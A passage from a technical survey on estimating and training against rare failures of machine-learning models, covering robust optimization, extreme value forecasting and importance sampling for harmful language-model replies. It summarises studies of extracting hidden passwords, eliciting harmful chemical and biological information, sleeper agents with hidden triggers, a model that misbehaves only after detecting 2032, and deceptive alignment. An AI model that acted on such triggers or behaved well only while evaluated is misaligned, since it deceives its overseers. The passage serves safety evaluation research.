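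Later work reduces the computation this takes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces* (2024) learns a map that turns an ordinary case into a worst-case one in a single pass. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) updates this map and the decision model in the same loop. *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025) adapts a pretrained image generator to produce images that a classifier gets wrong.

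A smooth map is poorly suited to a failure like F because it is continuous and so keeps neighbouring cases together. If the recorded cases form one connected cloud and F is an isolated region far away, a map that sends a few cases to F must also send others into the space between, where they may be meaningless. Smooth maps are much better suited to general shifts, such as higher demand everywhere.

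Many developers can only query a generator, without seeing its probabilities or changing its parameters. For this setting, *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) trains a second generator as the adversary and limits how far its samples can differ from the original generator's, as measured by Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport distance. In the paper's experiments, the resulting decisions cut the excess cost of inventory choices in rare situations by 60% and a navigation system's collisions by 50%, compared with decisions made by assuming the original generator was accurate.

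They also point out that constraints like that of GAS-DRO average the reconstruction loss over the training data, and this average may be a poor guide to the particular situation in which the model has to decide. If documents with instructions embedded in them make up one training case in 10,000, the adversary could raise the reconstruction loss on those documents by 100 while the average rose by only 0.01. Their own constraint applies separately to each situation, but its limit on the rise in expected loss is proportional to how steeply the loss can change, so the limit is weak when the loss jumps from 1 to 100.

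### Generators that memorise

A generator that has memorised its training data reproduces the empirical distribution, so a KL ball around it contains only reweightings of the recorded cases. GAS-DRO constrains the generator's reconstruction loss on the training data. Memorisation is easy to miss there because it lowers this loss, so a generator that copies the data easily satisfies the constraint.

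To detect memorisation, the developer can set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 interactions before fitting the generator. A much higher reconstruction loss on these than on the other 9,000 suggests memorisation, as do generated cases that lie much closer to the training examples than the held-out cases do.

Novel cases aren't necessarily failures, so the developer should also test the generator on a known failure. They remove every example of it from the data, refit the generator and draw, say, 100,000 cases. If none of them contains the failure, its probability under the generator is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, and an adversary that trains on fewer than 100,000 draws will probably miss it. If the generator is a language model, the developer can compute the probability of one exact wording of the failure, but this is only a lower limit on the probability of the whole failure region.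 Rare-event sampling can give a better estimate.

The test must use the same pretrained starting point as the real training run. A generator pretrained on the internet may produce a well-known attack type even after the developer has removed it from the interactions. What the generator learned in pretraining is useful, but it makes the test result too optimistic for a failure that nobody has written about.

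### Unrealistic cases and wrong scores

An adversary that searches for high losses also finds scoring errors. Suppose the generator produces F with probability g = 10⁻⁶ and a harmless kind of conversation with probability 10⁻⁴, and the judge wrongly gives the harmless kind a loss of 100, the same as F. A KL adversary multiplies both probabilities by the same factor because the losses are equal. About 99% of its high-loss cases would then be harmless conversations, and the model would learn to avoid them.

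Unrealistic cases can reduce performance even when their scores are right. In the grasping experiment, adding random assemblies of shapes to the training set lowered the reward on the original training objects from 0.890 to 0.866, whereas adding DRAGEN's more realistic objects raised it to 0.911.

DRAGEN gets its labels from a simulator. In GAS-DRO's forecasting task, the generator produces the whole sequence, including the value that the network should predict, so if it continues a sequence wrongly, the network learns a wrong answer. Michel and colleagues note that a useful ambiguity set often has to keep the relation between input and label the same as in the training data. But for some failures that relation changes. For example, a generator fitted to near misses in which larger deletions call for more confirmation would teach the agent to ask for confirmation before wiping a stolen laptop,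 when it should wipe the laptop at once.

For a chat model, the generator can write the user's messages, the current model can reply, and a judge can score the replies. As with the moved cases in a Wasserstein ball, people should read a sample of the generated cases with the highest losses and check that each could really happen and is scored correctly. If most of the sample fails either check, more training on the generated cases would make the model worse. Keeping real interactions in every batch, as DRAGEN does by adding new objects to the existing data, limits the harm from bad generated cases.

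### What the KL bound means for a finite sample

Whether the bound on KL(P₀‖P_φ) in GAS-DRO guarantees that the adversary stays near the data depends on what P₀ is. If P₀ is the empirical distribution and the data are continuous, as with carbon intensity, the KL divergence from its n separate points to any generator with a smooth density is infinite. The constant C in the bound contains the negative entropy of P₀, which is then also infinite, so the bound holds but doesn't guarantee that the adversary stays near the data.

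Text is discrete, so the divergence is finite but still uninformative. For n different conversations it equals

average of −ln P_φ(zᵢ) − ln n

If a typical recorded conversation has 1,000 words and the generator gives each word a probability of e⁻¹ on average, the first term is 1,000 and the divergence is about 991. A distribution in a likelihood ball of that radius can put nearly all its probability, 1 − e⁻⁹⁹¹, on unseen cases. A well-fitted generator avoids such extremes because of its structure and training, not because of the bound.

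If P₀ is instead the true distribution, the inequality limits the adversary, but it requires the reconstruction loss averaged over P₀. The training code averages the loss over the recorded sample, and for a memorising generator the two averages can differ greatly. The constant C is also unknown, because nobody knows the entropy of the true distribution. A developer therefore can't convert ε = 0.015 into a KL radius.

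The unknown entropy cancels when the developer compares two generators. For a language model, the developer averages −ln P_φ(z) over held-out interactions and subtracts the same average for the originally fitted generator. The difference, s, estimates how much the adversary's KL divergence from the true distribution has increased. If the adversary uses the fitted generator for a share 1 − q of its cases and produces F for the rest, s is at most −ln(1 − q). A limit of s therefore allows the adversary a failure probability of 1 − e⁻ˢ, which is about 1.5% for a limit of 0.015 and about 0.03%, the zero-failure bound, for a limit of 0.0003.

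Enforcing the smaller limit would be difficult. Adjusting a large generator usually changes the log-probability of individual conversations by far more than 0.0003, so an average over 1,000 held-out interactions would be too noisy to show whether the adversary had exceeded the limit. A practical alternative is to count failures. If the adversary produces severe failures in 5% of its draws, the developer can give generated cases a total weight of 0.006 in the training loss and recorded cases the remaining 0.994. Severe failures then make up 0.03% of the training weight, and the developer doesn't need to know the KL divergence.

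## Extrapolating from the largest losses and searching for failures

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a larger ball can get information about F in two other ways. One is to measure how quickly losses in the sample become rarer as they get larger, and extrapolate past the largest one. The other is to search for real failures and add them to the training data.

### Fitting the shape of the tail

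*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that estimates how often events more extreme than any on record will occur, such as a flood higher than any a town has measured. It relies on probabilities falling in a regular way far from the average, as they do in many distributions. In a *heavy tail*, the probability of exceeding a loss t is roughly proportional to t^(−κ), where κ is the *tail index*. With κ = 4, doubling the loss divides the probability by about 16. In a *light tail*, such as that of a normal distribution, the probability falls faster than any power of t.

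For a heavy tail, the developer picks a threshold u that a fraction α₀ of the recorded losses exceed. The *Hill estimator* then gives the tail index from those k losses:

κ = 1 / [average of ln(ℓᵢ/u)]

The loss that a much smaller fraction α of cases exceeds is about

u · (α₀/α)^(1/κ)

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 recorded losses exceed 0.2, and the average of log(loss/0.2) over those 100 is 0.25, so κ = 1/0.25 = 4. The loss exceeded once in 100,000 uses is then about 0.2 · 1,000^(1/4), or 1.12. CVaR at level 10⁻⁵ is κ/(κ − 1) times as large, about 1.5. The largest recorded loss would typically be near 0.63, so both estimates are extrapolations beyond the data.

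The standard error of κ is about κ/√k, here 0.4, and changing κ by that much moves the estimate from 1.12 to 0.96 or 1.36. The choice of tail matters more, since an exponential tail through the same threshold gives 0.5. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), only k of the n observations matter for extrapolation, so k is the effective sample size. Lowering the threshold raises k but includes losses that may not follow the tail's pattern.

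The loss also has to be graded, because 0-or-1 losses have no tail shape to fit.

### How common balls inflate tail risk

The extrapolated tail could be wrong, so a developer might consider a ball of nearby distributions around it. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) derives how this affects CVaR as the level α shrinks. These balls surround a smooth distribution with a tail of its own, whereas no distribution in a chi-squared or KL ball around the 10,000 recorded losses can give weight to a loss above the largest of them.

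For a Wasserstein ball, Deo measures distance between the losses themselves. Raising the worst fraction α of the losses by an amount d costs α · dᵐ, and the budget is rᵐ, so

worst-case CVaR = CVaR of the centre + r/α^(1/m)

If the loss has no cap, the ball with r = 0.01 and order 1 adds 1 to CVaR at level 0.01, 100 at level 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 at level 10⁻⁵. The increase is the same whether large losses are common or nearly impossible under the distribution at the ball's centre.

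Divergence balls inflate the tail because they include distributions with heavier tails than the centre. If f(t) grows like tˢ, with s above 1, and the centre has tail index κ, the worst-case CVaR grows roughly like α^(−s/((s−1)κ)) as α shrinks, instead of α^(−1/κ). For chi-squared, s is 2, which doubles the exponent. The table shows the asymptotic growth for κ = 3.

| | Growth in CVaR when α falls a thousandfold |
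|---|---|
| The heavy-tailed centre itself | 10 times |
| Wasserstein ball, order 2 | 32 times |
| Chi-squared ball | 100 times |
| Wasserstein ball, order 1 | 1,000 times |
| KL ball | infinite at every level |

For light tails, the chi-squared ball multiplies CVaR by only about 2 if the tail is exponential and 1.4 if it is normal, while the increase from a Wasserstein ball grows without limit relative to the true CVaR.

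Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024) found in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* that the worst-case CVaR over a KL ball is infinite when the ball is centered on a log-normal, Pareto or Student t distribution, but finite when it is centered on a normal distribution.

### A ball around an extrapolated tail

Deo's alternative changes both the centre of the ball and the divergence. The centre follows the recorded losses up to the threshold and the fitted tail beyond it. The divergence uses f(t) = e^(t−1) − t, which grows faster than any power. When a case becomes ten times as probable, f is about 8,093, compared with 81 for chi-squared, so the ball excludes tails much heavier than the centre's.

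Deo proves that the worst-case CVaR over this ball grows at the same rate as the true CVaR, even at levels of 1/n and below, where the sample has too few losses to average. For light tails, the ratio of the two tends to 1. For heavy tails, only the ratio of their logarithms does, so the estimate could still be, for example, twice the true value. The result holds for a range of radii and thresholds, provided that the loss distribution has a regular tail of one of the two types.

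In simulations with 500 losses and a radius of 0.1, the robust estimate was at least as high as the true CVaR in more than 95 of 100 repetitions at every level tested. Its worst underestimate was 25%, compared with over 60% for a chi-squared ball around a fitted normal distribution. When the tail was light, its overestimate was about half that of a chi-squared ball around the same extrapolated centre.

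Deo then replaced a tenth of the losses with draws from a log-normal distribution. When the original distribution was heavy-tailed, the method's estimates covered the true CVaR in 87% to 93% of repetitions, against 60% to 70% for a Wasserstein ball of order 1 around the sample. This is a fair test of a slightly irregular tail, but it doesn't test failures missing from the sample. A sample of 500 contains about 50 of the log-normal losses, while the 10,000 interactions contain no F.

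The results on real data are similar. Deo split Danish fire-insurance claims into 30 windows of 200 and compared each window's estimate of CVaR at level 0.03 with the value from the full dataset. In 26 windows, the estimate fell between the full-data value and the chi-squared ball's estimate. Each window still had about six claims in its tail, so this didn't test extrapolation to levels below 1/n. In a simulated hedging problem, the method chose how often to rebalance a portfolio, and the true CVaR of its choice was within 10% of the best achievable.

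### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Jones and colleagues apply extreme value theory to the probability that a query gets a harmful reply. Even when every sampled reply is a refusal, this probability varies between queries, and the highest values show how close the model is to failing.

The forecast turns each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. If the line holds, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if −ln p is 16 for the riskiest query in 100 and 8 for the riskiest in 1,000, the forecast is 4 for 10,000 queries and 2 for 100,000. These four values correspond to probabilities of about 10⁻⁷, 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.14.

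They tested this on models' willingness to give out dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

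Schwarzer and Niekum later found that the forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, in one example by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They gave the models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues had generated all their queries about a given substance from one prompt. Real prompts are more varied, which may explain the difference.

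Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into three parts. Random variation in the highest scores affects every model and usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. The third part, the *occupancy term*, appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, and always makes the forecast too low.

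A forecast also depends on good estimates of the individual probabilities, and very small probabilities take many samples to estimate. The rare-event sampling method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) could supply these estimates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used their own estimator in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They split 7,725 reworded harmful queries at random, and the estimates for 30% of them accurately predicted the worst-case risk on the rest. The set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries, so a random split puts versions of nearly every query on both sides. This is an easier test than predicting the risk on new topics.

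### Why extrapolation misses F

F belongs to the occupancy term. In the worked example, no loss other than F's exceeds 1, and the fitted tail with κ = 4 describes only those other losses. It gives a loss of 100 or more a probability of

0.01 · (100/0.2)^(−4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹³

The true probability of losses this large is 10⁻⁵, about 60 million times what the fitted tail gives. At radius 0.1, Deo's ball can raise the fitted probability by a factor of at most about 28, so it is still about two million times too low.

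Fitting a better curve would not help, because the ordinary losses follow the same pattern whether or not F exists. Extrapolation can work in cases like the two-feature agent from the discussion of carry-over, where the recorded deletions have x₁ = 0.1 or 1 and the database failure has x₁ = 10. The share of deletions at or above a given size falls from 1 at x₁ = 0.1 to 0.01 at x₁ = 1. If it keeps falling a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in size, about one deletion in 10,000 is at least as large as the database.

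The hidden-instruction failure has x₂ = 10, and x₂ is 0 in every recorded case. Multivariate extreme value methods estimate the probability of a remote region by shrinking it toward the data, counting the cases it then contains and scaling the count down. The region around x₂ = 10 contains no recorded cases however far the developer shrinks it, so the estimate is 0.

Extrapolation also has a weakness as a training objective, because it produces loss values without the prompts and replies that would cause them. The threshold and the tail index both come from recorded losses, so the current model and the one that handles F safely get the same value. Training on an extrapolated CVaR can shrink the tail of the recorded kinds of error, but it can affect F only through carry-over.

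### Importance sampling

A developer who suspects what F looks like can search for it directly. *Importance sampling* draws cases from a sampler that produces failures often, then corrects for oversampling them. If P(z) is the true probability of case z and S(z) is its probability under the sampler, each draw gets the weight P(z)/S(z). The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of draws.

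Suppose the sampler produces F in 1% of draws and keeps the different versions of F in their true proportions. Every failure then has the weight 10⁻⁵/10⁻² = 10⁻³. In 10,000 draws, the developer expects about 100 failures, and the estimate is

100 · 10⁻³ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁵

The number of failures varies by about 10 from run to run, so the estimate is accurate to within about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need ten million draws to be as precise.

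The estimate is correct on average, but a single run is less reliable when the sampler covers failures unevenly. Suppose F has two forms, each with true probability 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the sampler produces the first in 1% of draws but the second only once in a million. About 99% of runs contain none of the second form and give an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the probability of F, which is half the true value. In the other 1%, a single draw with a weight of 5 makes the estimate about 50 times too high.

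The weights also require P(z). When the prompt is fixed and only the reply varies, the developer can compute the exact probability of any reply from the language model. For prompts, nobody knows P, so the developer has to use a model of what users ask, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well that model matches real prompts.

### Estimators for language models

Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and estimate how often the model replies harmfully. They sample from a version of the model altered to produce harmful replies more often, blended with the original so that every reply the original could give remains possible.

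One study tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Importance sampling could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needed. Harmless-looking rewordings of a request often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so developers can learn little about similar prompts from an estimate for one prompt.

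*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains a sampler for rarer events by adjusting the model's weights. Angell and colleagues need examples of the target behaviour to build their sampler, but this method requires only a smooth training signal that points toward the event. It also limits how far the sampler departs from the original model, because a sampler that concentrates on the easiest failures gives unstable importance weights.

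They tested it on over 300 events, such as the appearance of particular words, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For word events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used to train the sampler. On the smaller model, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. That precision is modest but enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion.

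Eshra and colleagues' method varies the prompt and needs no access to the model's internals. It draws 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe replies, and generates new prompts around those. It repeats this until it reaches the target severity, then estimates the probability of a reply that severe by multiplying the fractions kept in each round by the final fraction that reaches the target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three rounds of keeping 10% and a final fraction of 0.335 gave a probability of 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ that a reply would run past 20,000 tokens (word fragments), using 3,700 queries.

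These probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, and using a different distribution changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The method also works only if severity rises gradually toward the failure, so it would probably miss F if F is an isolated spike.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, with extrapolation from the scores that small language models assign to possible next words. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling.

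### Adding a found failure to the objective

Once a search has found F, the developer can add it to the 10,000 recorded interactions, and reweighting objectives can then account for it. The weight it is given matters a great deal. The table assumes that 5% of the recorded interactions have loss 1 and the rest have loss 0.

| Objective | F missing | 100 copies, each weighted like a recorded case | One copy, weighted like a recorded case | F with total probability 10⁻⁵ |
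|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.050 | 1.04 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| CVaR, α = 10⁻² | 1 | 99 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| CVaR, α = 10⁻³ | 1 | 100 | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| CVaR, α = 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.9 |

With the correct weight, the last column gives the values under the true distribution P. If the developer adds all 100 failures from the importance-sampling run as ordinary examples, F makes up 1% of the data, a thousand times its true rate. A model that avoided F but had loss 1 on every ordinary interaction would then have an average loss of 0.99, lower than the current model's 1.04. The developer can correct for this by multiplying the loss on each found failure by its importance weight of 10⁻³, which brings F's total weight back to its true rate of about 10⁻⁵.

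If the search gives no probability for F, the zero-failure bound still limits its total weight to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, or three copies in 10,000.

KL and chi-squared balls can also raise the weight of F if the reference distribution gives it some probability. From a starting weight of 10⁻⁵, a chi-squared ball with the usual statistical radius of 0.000384 can raise it to at most 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, and a radius of 1 allows up to about 0.003. A developer who has given F too much weight should keep the radius small, because the ball can increase that weight further.

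The weights matter most when preventing F makes the model worse at something else, and much less when a large network can fit every case.

If F is a rare reply to a common prompt, its probability changes whenever the model does. The developer therefore has to repeat the search after training, because the old failures may have become improbable and others more likely.

### Evidence on training against found failures

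Schwarzer and Niekum trained a small language model not to reveal a password hidden in its instructions. Most of the prompts were moderately hard attempts to extract it, and 0.32% were much stronger attacks. Training directly against leaks on 33 passwords cut the highest leak probability on seven new passwords by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a separate check on a 4-billion-parameter model, the original leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, and the trained version never leaked it.

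This is strong evidence that training can remove a kind of failure the search has found. But the test attacks were of the same kinds as the training attacks, and Schwarzer and Niekum had tuned the strongest ones against the original model. A new search against the trained model might find other weaknesses.

They also trained an agent to cross grids in which 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. Training on these layouts along with the ordinary ones cut its worst shortfall on new layouts by a factor of about 2.6 and improved its average performance. But when they first trained models on the toxic user prompts, the replies collapsed because the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour acted at the wrong point in the reply. Developers therefore need to check ordinary replies as well as failures.

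Their main proposal uses found failures to make forecasts more accurate. It repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, then trains the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the first to the second. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold. Training for accuracy alone is risky because a model can also match its forecast by failing more. Without a safeguard, the highest leak probability rose from 0.11 to over 0.5, so their method blocks updates that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

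The evidence is worse for failures with hidden triggers, such as those of the sleeper agents, which could survive adversarial training. Eshra and colleagues suggest training on the severe cases from their search but have not tested this.

### What a search can miss

If the search never finds a type of failure, that type stays out of the training data, and reweighting the data cannot add it. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can miss a behaviour because it searches the wrong kind of input or stops at a lesser failure. It can also find failures too rare to occur in use, and giving these a large weight may make the model worse for no benefit.

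*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search would miss this failure if none of its prompts suggested that date, however many it tried. Yang and colleagues' method doesn't need an observed failure, but someone must still specify the event.

A search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 10,000 draws from the sampler contain no failure, the rule of three limits the failure's probability under the sampler to 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the sampler produces the failure at least 1,000 times as often as real use does, its probability in real use is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷. But the developer can't know that factor for a failure nobody has found, and a sampler built to find one kind of failure may make another kind rarer. If half the draws come from the real-use distribution, the sampler produces every failure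 at least half as often as real use does. The bound is then 6 × 10⁻⁴, twice the bound from 10,000 ordinary interactions.

Some researchers hope to estimate a failure's probability from a model's internals, without having to produce it. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents this as a possible defence against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. Wu and Hilton explain that training a model to lower such an estimate would generalise adversarial training. The two are much the same when the estimate is based on failures already found, but an estimate based on internals could be above zero even when no search has found a failure. Wu and Hilton argue that guarantees about worst-case behaviour will need better estimators than the ones they tested, and they tested only small models and single-word outputs.
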